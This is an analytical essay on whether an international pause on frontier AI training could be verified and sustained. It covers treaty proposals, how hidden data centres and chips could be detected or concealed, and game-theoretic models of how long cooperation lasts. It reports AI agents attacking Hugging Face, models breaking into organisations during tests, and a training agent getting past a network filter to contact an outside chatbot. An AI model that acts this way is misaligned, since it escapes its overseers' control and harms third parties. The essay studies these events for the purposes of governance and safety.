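*AI 2040* is a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group recommends the scenario's course of action, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Both declare their computing power and open their research to each other, and training takes place only in audited data centres.

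Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify what it did, with no single global regulator. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the plan also prepares for the agreement's collapse by making any computing capacity built under it easy to destroy. Either the rival would hold a switch that could disable the capacity, or it would be built in a third country. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada, so that an attack on a data centre would not be an attack on a superpower's own territory. Semafor's columnist found the plan's economics more convincing than its politics, which he compared to a fairy tale.

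*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons for rejecting a complete and permanent pause. The pause would almost certainly break down within years or decades, and the race would then resume, perhaps between more hostile governments. Also, the longer the pause lasted, the more likely a secret project would be to succeed. MIRI would address the same risks by adding controls on research and keeping the halt in place for as long as the danger lasts.

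All these treaties would need China's participation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also describes a stopgap that the United States could adopt alone, requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside users and none to improve models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds Chinese developers six to seven months behind, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. It concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. This supports limited restrictions more than a full pause, because Chinese companies could still study the models Americans had already released and then overtake them.

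### A limit below existing models

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit MIRI proposed. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit. Critics can fairly ask why a treaty should ban new models that are weaker than those already in public use.

Scher and colleagues reply that existing models could stay in use and that the limit has to allow for error, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Training methods also improve, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in some future year will be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. Scher and colleagues also point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The treaty shows that governments will sometimes accept a limit below what they already have.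 But those ships cost their governments money, whereas AI models earn money for their owners, as whaling did for whalers.

A low limit should also leave more time to respond to a breakout, since the violator would have further to go. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which *AI breakout time* takes as a precedent for an AI pause, limited Iran's enriched uranium for the same reason. The argument is weaker for AI because Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, while MIRI's draft leaves existing models in place, so a violator could start with its strongest one. The limit on further training of existing models therefore matters more than the ban on new ones, and it is also the one a violator could break in weeks with a small group of chips.

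FLOP is only a rough measure of danger. Researchers have observed a link between computation and ability, but no theory guarantees that it will continue. Scholefield and colleagues list alternatives, such as a model's design or the quality of its training data, but nobody has a standard way to measure those. MIRI's draft lets the agency exempt projects such as medical software and self-driving cars, even if they use more computation than the ban allows. This would reduce the burden on industry, but it would also give companies a reason to describe their work as medical.

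Others could object that a limit on training covers too little. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inference among the activities that authorities may need to restrict, for example to prevent AI systems from doing uncontrolled AI research. Scher and colleagues agree that if running an existing model can already cause catastrophic harm, a treaty must control inference too, which would take more invasive checks. Their draft assumes that the halt comes before anyone has trained such a model. That assumption looked safer in 2025 than it does now that AI agents have attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without their developers intending it. Holliday points out that models could not train their successors on inference-only chips. They could still look for more efficient ways to train, which would help anyone who broke the pause. The drafters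 thus have the same difficulty with scope as those who tried to ban cloning, and the activity they must define is changing faster.

### Research limits and safety work

Bans on AI research could slow safety research, because the two overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and researchers often learn how a model fails by training altered versions of it.

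Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they would keep the ban as narrow as possible. Their draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations. Safety researchers could also keep studying existing models, which still cheat on tasks, lie to users and produce forbidden material in response to cleverly worded requests. But any run above 10²² FLOP would have to use a technique on the approved list, even if researchers wanted to try a safer one, and either the United States or China could veto additions to the list.

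Some problems may not show up in today's models, a deeper difficulty that the biologists of 1974 did not face. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in more advanced systems, which their treaty would forbid anyone to build. They would answer that humanity could not recover from a failure in such a system, so nobody should learn about these problems by trial. That is a good reason to stop, but researchers would then have to solve the hardest part of the problem largely in theory, or wait for a supervised restart.

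Some people hope a pause could be short because AI itself could do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be riskier to build. The early systems might also be impossible to trust. Scher and colleagues say that nobody should be confident that the approach would work, but they do not claim that it would fail.

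Other proposals leave more room for research. *Executive summary* describes Plan A, which would slow the race but continue work on controlling AI. The hardwired pause would allow research in scientific preserves. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests letting American and Chinese inspectors read the internal messages, code and computing records of each other's companies, which would reveal nearly everything to a rival. The inspectors could then enforce a narrow rule, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, without restricting the rest of the field.

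### When a pause would end

Under MIRI's draft, the conditions for lifting the halt might include several years of proven success in AI safety research, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. Leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open.

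None of these conditions specifies who would judge whether it had been met. They also mix technical questions with political ones. A government worried about jobs could oppose lifting the halt long after researchers had solved the technical problem, much as happened with whaling. If its consent were needed, it could keep the halt in place, and China and the United States would each have that power from the start.

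Scher and colleagues defend a long halt by arguing that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. A five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk and still be too short, whereas leaders could end a longer one early. This reasonably answers the complaint that decades are excessive, but it does not reassure a government that fears the halt will outlast the danger. Japan's experience with the whaling moratorium would give such a government reason to worry.

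The expected ten years of the hardwired pause depend instead on how long it would take for better training methods to make the restrictions ineffective, so the pause could end while frontier models were as dangerous as before. The proposal by Eichengreen and colleagues would at least give governments a rough date to prepare for. A conditional treaty needs no common end date, because each pause applies to a particular model and would end when the institutes accepted that model. But the institutes would have to rely on tests, and existing tests cannot show that a model is safe.

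## How a breach of an AI pause could be detected

Most proposals for an AI pause would work only if outsiders could measure the computation used in a training run, which is harder for smaller runs. The computers used to train a leading model fill buildings that satellites can photograph, while the smallest run that MIRI's draft treaty would monitor needs about as much equipment as fits in a cupboard.

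### What a large training run reveals

During training, the chips split the work and constantly exchange results over a fast internal network, so they usually sit close together. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which the building must remove. A large run therefore leaves evidence in chip purchases, electricity use, cooling equipment and network cables, and among the people who build and operate the site.

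Some arithmetic gives the scale. Nvidia's H100, the chip that many proposals use as a unit, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, according to Scher and colleagues. Suppose it averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose also that it draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the building's cooling and other equipment. Then

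chips needed = total FLOP / (4 × 10¹⁴ × length of run in seconds)

In ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half the rough estimate given earlier for GPT-6 Astra, would need about 161,000 chips to finish in that time.

| Run | Length | H100 chips | Cost of chips (2025 prices) | Power | Power with chips three years newer |
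|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 90 days | 161,000 | $5 billion | 225 MW | 55 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 30 days | 960 | $30 million | 1.4 MW | 0.33 MW |
| 10²² FLOP | 30 days | 10 | $300,000 | 14 kW | 3 kW |

The last column is based on a trend cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025): chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, or about four times as much after three years. Real data centres hold chips of several ages, so their power use would probably fall between the two columns.

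Developers can also do more computation on the same chip. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses an 8-bit format, which doubles an H100's top speed, and that the chip reaches half of that speed. Under these assumptions, the chip performs about 2.5 times as many operations as in the table, and the largest run needs only 65,000 chips and 91 MW. Each of these changes makes a run of a given size easier to hide.

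### Finding a hidden data centre

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked at what size each detection method stops working. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

Cooling equipment is the best sign of a large AI data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre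 container with ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer that fits this pattern. His program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four is a very small sample, but the cooling equipment explains the result.

Electricity records can help reveal a data centre because, unlike an office, it uses nearly constant power day and night, but they become less useful as data centres get smaller. By a 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, but investigators could work through a list of that length. At 100 kW, millions of American customers have a similar load. Utilities would also have to hand over their records, and a government could avoid them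 by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that some aircraft carriers have reactors producing up to the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 MW.

Other physical evidence is better for confirming a suspicion than for starting a search. Sensors can pick up vibration and noise from cooling machinery, even if it is underground, but someone has to place them near the site. The network traffic typical of training stays inside the building. Technicians, suppliers and whistleblowers may reveal a site regardless of what the building looks like, but a small site involves fewer of them.

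Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but that the chances fall sharply below that size. If a government did try to hide a site, searchers could not rule out one of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues similarly think that a site with 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find, and that finding one with 1,000 is uncertain. This agreement is limited evidence because there is little public research on the question. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their figure rests on a single open analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that deliberate concealment is under-researched.

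The figure describes a cluster of chips, whereas a pause would limit the total computation in a run. A small cluster can reach a large total if it has enough time. At the rate assumed above, hidden clusters would reach three possible limits in these times:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
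| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9 months |

These limits span the bans in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, so the minimum detectable run has no single value. If outsiders could reliably find any cluster above 10,000 chips, they could enforce a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP by looking for buildings, since a smaller cluster would need most of a decade to reach that limit. They could not enforce MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP that way, because a cluster of 1,000 chips would break it in a month.

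### Following the chips

Low limits therefore depend on knowing where the chips are. The LessWrong post *If you can't trust then verify* compares chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, a single scarce material that inspectors can count. The comparison is helpful, but the number of chips needed for a model of a given ability falls every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

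New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at their factories could register each chip and track it through packaging and sale to a declared building. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also proposes identity checks on chip buyers and on customers who rent computing power. A factory that refused inspection would have to stop making AI chips. China's emerging chip industry complicates this, because inspectors would need access there too. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

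Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, and has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. It has located the buildings that hold only about 15 per cent, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips would be hard to hide in one place because they would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, but about 100,000 would be enough for the largest hidden cluster in the table above.

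A register would start with whatever governments chose to declare, and those declarations could be false. The whaling commission's statistics, for example, included falsified Soviet catch figures. Spot checks can test the declarations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines checks on chips already sold abroad, which could also be used under a later treaty. The institute points out that such checks only detect violations, so someone still has to investigate and act on them.

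### Checking a declared data centre

At a declared site, inspectors know that the chips exist and need to find out what the chips are used for. Under most proposals, companies could keep running existing models, often on the same chips they had used for training.

MIRI's draft would begin with on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. Both have precedents in the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 cameras, and the US regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. AI Frontiers compares evading such inspectors to taking off from an airport without anyone in the control tower noticing.

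Inspectors could also check by sight which cables connect the chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so slow cables would let the chips run models but make large-scale training impractical.

Usage logs take more work to verify. The operator declares what each group of chips did and when. Inspectors then repeat a random sample of that work, on chips they trust, and compare the results. Suppose that 1 per cent of the declared work was false and that repeating a false entry always exposed it. Inspectors who repeated *n* random entries would find at least one false entry with probability

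1 − 0.99ⁿ

so about 300 entries would give them a 95 per cent chance. This does not catch work that the operator left out of the log altogether. Separate measurements of power, heat and network traffic help there, because a chip that was supposed to be idle uses more electricity when it is working.

Eventually, chips might count their own operations and sign the record with a secret key that their owners cannot extract, which would let outsiders check that nobody had altered it. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want chips that will not run without a current licence or that stop at a FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a competent state with a lot to lose if caught. They hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years. MIRI cautions in its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods that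 current chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

Until then, the draft requires operators to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors cannot establish, and inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. Harack and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

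Visits to the largest sites would come too late, so inspectors or instruments would have to be there all the time. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within twelve hours of an international airport, but the 161,000 chips in the example would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four hours. The draft also allows lighter physical inspection and more automated checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Governments would probably insist on this, but a government planning a breach would prefer to use those sites.

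### What weakens the evidence

A developer could spread a run over several places. Seventeen sites could hold the 161,000 chips with fewer than 10,000 at each, and each site would draw about 13 MW. However, connections between sites are slower than those inside a building, and they carry traffic that would otherwise have stayed inside one building. More sites also mean more staff who might disclose the run. MIRI's draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work together, and it would ban research on training across scattered machines. Daley calls detecting a distributed run a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from detecting a secret cluster. Monitors might know about every site and still have to work out that several of them were sharing one run.

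Better algorithms do more lasting damage to detection because they keep reducing the computation needed to train a given model. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in four years, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could train it in 36 days instead of eight years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could lower the legal limit whenever a model matched earlier results with less computation. This would keep the rule up to date but push the limit further below what anyone can detect. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect searching for hidden sites to fail before tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones.

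Models can also become more capable after training. Daley notes that letting a finished model spend more computation on reasoning before it answers can add new abilities without another training run. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore includes inference computing among the things that parties might need to verify. A reader of Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, *Is a pause enforceable*, objected that a pause that allowed inference would be harder to monitor, and Scher and colleagues accept that inference is harder to check than training.

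Permitted work can hide forbidden work, as it did on Soviet whaling ships. One per cent of the 161,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days while the rest processed customers' questions. Satellites and power meters outside the building could not detect this. Inspectors could find it by rerunning enough of the logged work or checking cables, but companies and governments may refuse the access this requires.

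### Fallout, earthquakes and mines

Fallout let a country prove from its own territory that another had tested a bomb in the air. A training run produces nothing similar, though the finished model perhaps comes closest. If its owner released it, others could test it, and a model much more capable than legal training could produce would be hard to explain. But that evidence would come after the breach, and the owner could keep the model secret.

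A training run on more than about 10,000 chips is similar to a mine in Antarctica in that someone has to build, supply and maintain the site, which gives outsiders time to notice it. However, Antarctica has no legal mines, whereas hundreds of large data centres operate lawfully. Satellites can show that a data centre exists but not what it is used for. Observers could therefore disagree about the purpose of a declared site even when they can see it, as they did with the Russian survey ship.

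Detecting a site with about 1,000 chips is most like detecting a small underground nuclear explosion among earthquakes. The site produces evidence, but so do many innocent sources. The problem is much harder than the one seismologists faced. In 1958, experts expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that they could not tell from a five-kiloton explosion. Between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres are as large as a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, and hospitals and cold stores add to the total. Governments that could not agree on whether to allow three or seven inspections a year would have to choose which of these sites to inspect. Seismologists eventually found a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether new methods could do the same for small data centres.

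Ten chips give off no signal that would help outsiders detect them. They are comparable to a cloned embryo in a fertility clinic, which outsiders would discover only if someone involved told them.

### Daley's three warnings

In August 2026 Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, drew three warnings from the history of arms control. He applied them to a less demanding agreement than a pause, under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size and let monitors check it. He assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that did would not want to give its rival any warning. Daley does not claim to know which expectation is right.

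Coe and Vaynman explain why inspection can endanger the country being inspected. To check the size of a training run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Daley considers AI harder to monitor than missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, but easier than biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon.

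He also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. Even a series of reports stating only that a site had complied might show how often a laboratory ran experiments or how often its chips broke down. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite images, hiring information and publications. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI might extract from data the government hands over now.

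The third warning, from Gallagher's history of the test-ban talks, is that governments cannot rely on instruments to determine how much monitoring is enough. They would have to decide how large a secret training run the monitors must catch, how quickly, and with what probability. Some objections to the monitoring would identify real defects, but others would come from people who opposed any agreement and could cite any imaginable way of evading it as proof that verification had failed.

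Daley mainly argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access. Monitors are then less certain that it is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of verification. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis may not help, because if monitors can learn more from limited data, the other side has reason to release even less.

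This argument rests on analogy, because no government has yet monitored another's training runs. The nuclear record supports much of it, but also suggests that better monitoring does not always require better access. Distant seismometers eventually became good enough to do most of what American negotiators had wanted inspectors to do. Even so, doubts about detecting small tests helped to defeat the comprehensive test ban treaty in the US Senate, which supports Daley's third warning.

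The equivalent for AI would be a method that proves the size of a training run and reveals little else. Daley calls this "filterability", and he wants the inspected side to be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley thinks nobody has yet shown that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also proposes joint trials of possible evasions, with the assumptions agreed in advance and the funding disclosed, to make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical doubt whenever agreement is near. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on comparable seismic work, a pace far too slow for AI.

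Timing matters as much as accuracy. Daley points out that monitors get no warning if they discover a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. He therefore wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity. A ninety-day run would leave time for that, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would pass MIRI's limit in only three days, so governments would have to find the chips before anyone used them.

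## Whether an AI pause would last

A pause could end even if breaches were detected in time. The Soviet Union ended the 1958 testing pause openly, and the whaling nations used exits their treaty allowed. An AI pause could end the same way if a government or company decided that resuming training was worth the response it would provoke. How soon that happened would depend on how much the government or company was losing by halting and how much it could gain by leaving first.

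### What a halt would cost

Nobody has paused an industry growing this fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. Later revenue figures are less certain. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) relies on a single source. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* gives firmer figures for spending plans, reporting that the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, up 77 per cent in a year.

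AI companies would keep much of their revenue during a pause that still allowed inference, because customers would keep paying for existing models. Their profits might even rise for a while, since they would save the cost of training and no rival could overtake them. Chipmakers, companies hoping to catch up, and investors who had paid for growth would lose out. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for stock market listings that could break records, although OpenAI has postponed its own this year. A company that has just sold shares on the promise of better models has a strong reason to oppose a pause on building them.

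Governments may care more about the lead in AI than about the money. A superpower that fell behind in nuclear testing had heavier or less efficient warheads, but it could still destroy its rival, and a country that gave up whaling lost no power. An AI lead could matter more because AI systems help with AI research, so the country ahead may improve faster. A government might fear that a rival with much stronger systems would gain lasting control over it.

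Leads in AI have so far been short. If Chinese developers stayed within six or seven months of American ones, a country that broke a pause might gain only a few months. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to lock in an advantage, and a government that thinks it might be will find a pause much harder to accept.

### What companies did in 2026

Some AI companies paused part of their training in 2026. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It then paused some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

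Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It released a new model the day after publishing that statement.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It promised to resume only when it was confident in new safeguards. The pause went further than most proposed treaties, which would not restrict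 inference. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

These pauses are weak evidence that a treaty would hold. Each followed an accident inside the company, which decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to continue. None required a rival to stop, and a delay of a few weeks did little commercial harm. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that by the end of September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The pauses do show that a company can stop major training work at short notice, as a treaty might require.

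Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is better evidence of whether a pause would last. The company dropped its earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The change is easy to defend, because a company that stops alone loses customers to rivals who may be less careful, but it makes a pause least likely when the race is closest.

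### Why the time to respond shrinks

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long two rival countries could keep a pause when each could secretly break it. In the paper, one country leads and the other follows. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap shrinks.

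If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap at the start, a is the progress the follower makes each month by its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the follower is 30 units behind and advances 5 units a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. It is six months behind at that speed. But when half the gap has gone, diffusion adds only 2 units a month, and the follower takes about twelve months to draw level. A leader that stops therefore has more time than its lead suggests.

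Growing computing power then shortens that time. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause and double their computing power every six months. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year. After a year, the follower in the example could make 2 units of progress a month on its own. Its AI has not improved, because it has kept to the pause, but if it broke the agreement at that point it would catch up in about eight months. In Gan's fuller calculation, in which research also speeds up as models improve, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

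The catch-up time sets the response window, the period in which the leader can discover a breach and restart its own work before it loses its lead. To see whether the window is long enough, Gan gives each outcome a value for each country:

| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It breaks the pause and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

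These values combine the chance of a catastrophe, the cost of development and the worth of controlling the most powerful AI. For example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause and 40 per cent if both race.

A country that cheats and is caught ends up in a race, worth 1.0, because the other side restarts. If its rival catches it with probability p, cheating does not pay when

3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5

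which means that p must be at least 32 per cent. Monitors who make an average of m discoveries a month catch a breach within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). For that to reach 32 per cent, m must be at least 0.383/w, so a shorter window takes more monitoring.

Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27m, where m is the number of discoveries a month. A country gains 1.5 from a pause over a race, so it will pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, discoveries a month. That rate is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth, even though the gap between the two countries' AI has not changed.

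### Testing the eighteen months

Gan calls the date illustrative, and it moves a long way when his inputs change. *Agreements Have a Clock* reports these results:

| Change to the example | How long cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | To month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | To month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | To month 10.9 |
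| Computing power doubles every three months | To month 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | To month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

The minimum level of detection that deters cheating still lets a secret breakout succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from the pause on monitoring, Gan's figure of 0.056 discoveries a month implies only a 49 per cent chance of catching a breach begun in the first month, when there are twelve months left to detect it. Later breaches would be harder to catch. A legislature that insisted on a better than even chance of catching a cheat would reject the agreement, and American senators have wanted more than that from a test ban.

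Gan's example looks optimistic about monitoring. It assumes governments can buy any amount of it. More money would pay for more inspectors at declared data centres, but it might do little to find a hidden cluster of a thousand chips. His monitoring cost also leaves out the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

Other assumptions make the calculation look pessimistic. The follower's catch-up time shrinks only because chips that can do research keep accumulating. The ten-year chip plan and MIRI's draft treaty would both restrict those chips, and if the follower's research capacity stopped growing, its catch-up time would stay at twelve months. Companies might also buy fewer chips during a pause, though they would still want many for inference. Being overtaken might not matter, either. In Gan's calculation, a follower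 that broke out on the first day of a 36-month pause would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because its own research is so much faster. The breakout's value of 3.2 therefore depends on a temporary lead being valuable.

The follower in the example depends heavily on diffusion, which accounts for 81 per cent of its initial progress. Gan infers that figure from assumed lags rather than measuring it. ChinaTalk's estimate that the Chinese lag would roughly double without American models to learn from also points to heavy diffusion, but does not confirm the figure. If diffusion accounted for 41 per cent, and the follower's own research for more, cooperation would hold only to month 2.5. China's efforts to build its own chips could therefore shorten the life of an agreement even if China never broke it.

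A pause enforced by the threat of restarting development could fail if governments fear a race too much or too little. Gan's outcome values assume milder risks than the scenario he took from the AI Futures Project, in which a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. With that figure, a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When the danger at full speed is only 25 per cent, the threat works from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

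Gan does not claim that countries would cooperate whenever cooperation is possible, because a race is also a stable outcome if each expects the other to cheat. His model covers a single round of decisions and leaves out false alarms. Cooperation could be easier if countries expect to keep dealing with each other, as it often is between rivals in that position. The AI Futures Project wants a five-year pause, three times as long as the example allows, so that pause would need several of the terms that allow a longer one.

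### Setting the limit by breakout time

The same reasoning affects where a treaty should set its limit. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Negotiators of an AI treaty could likewise choose a minimum breakout time, the time a determined cheat would need to go from permitted AI to dangerous AI, and set the limit low enough to guarantee it.

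An early pause would leave more time to respond to a breakout than a limit just below the danger point, because AI progress may speed up as models take over more of the research. In Gan's calculation, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. It takes 15 months to reach the halfway point on his scale of ability and only three more to reach the end. A pause at the halfway point would therefore leave about three months to respond, compared with 18 for a pause at the beginning. Both times would be shorter if companies added chips during the pause.

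With a breakout time of two or three years, governments could misjudge it by a year or more and still have time to act. A breakout time that long might also require companies to delete their strongest models, because a cheat could start from those. Deletion would work only for models that companies keep on their own servers, so no treaty could stop a cheat from starting with the best model already released for download.

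Companies would resist deletion far more than a freeze, because deletion would destroy the products that bring in their revenue. A limit that fell whenever training became cheaper would also make it hard for them to plan, since a product that was legal one year might be banned the next. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and calculate how much more it needed for a bomb, but nobody can similarly measure how far a model is from being dangerous. Two governments could examine the same model and disagree in good faith about whether the breakout time was three years or six months.

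### Deciding when it ends

Negotiators would also have to decide how a pause should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews eight earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and finds that none sets a condition for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover a party that wants to leave early. Finke expects the limit on training to rise in steps and calls the trigger for each rise a relaxation condition.

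Finke thinks a good condition should reflect the true level of risk, leave little room for argument about whether the parties have met it, respect national sovereignty and have some precedent. He ranks accuracy first. It is also the hardest to achieve, because governments would have to agree on why they had paused. One government might fear losing control of AI, another might fear a rival's weapons, and a third might fear unemployment. Companies would also try to satisfy the wording of a condition whether or not AI had become safer.

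Each of the obvious conditions for ending a pause has a defect. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies would prepare for it by stockpiling chips, and lobbyists would know when to press for an end. A long period without AI accidents is some evidence of safety, but someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident, and the record would cover only the weaker models that the treaty allowed. A council of experts could judge safety better, though governments might not accept its verdict.

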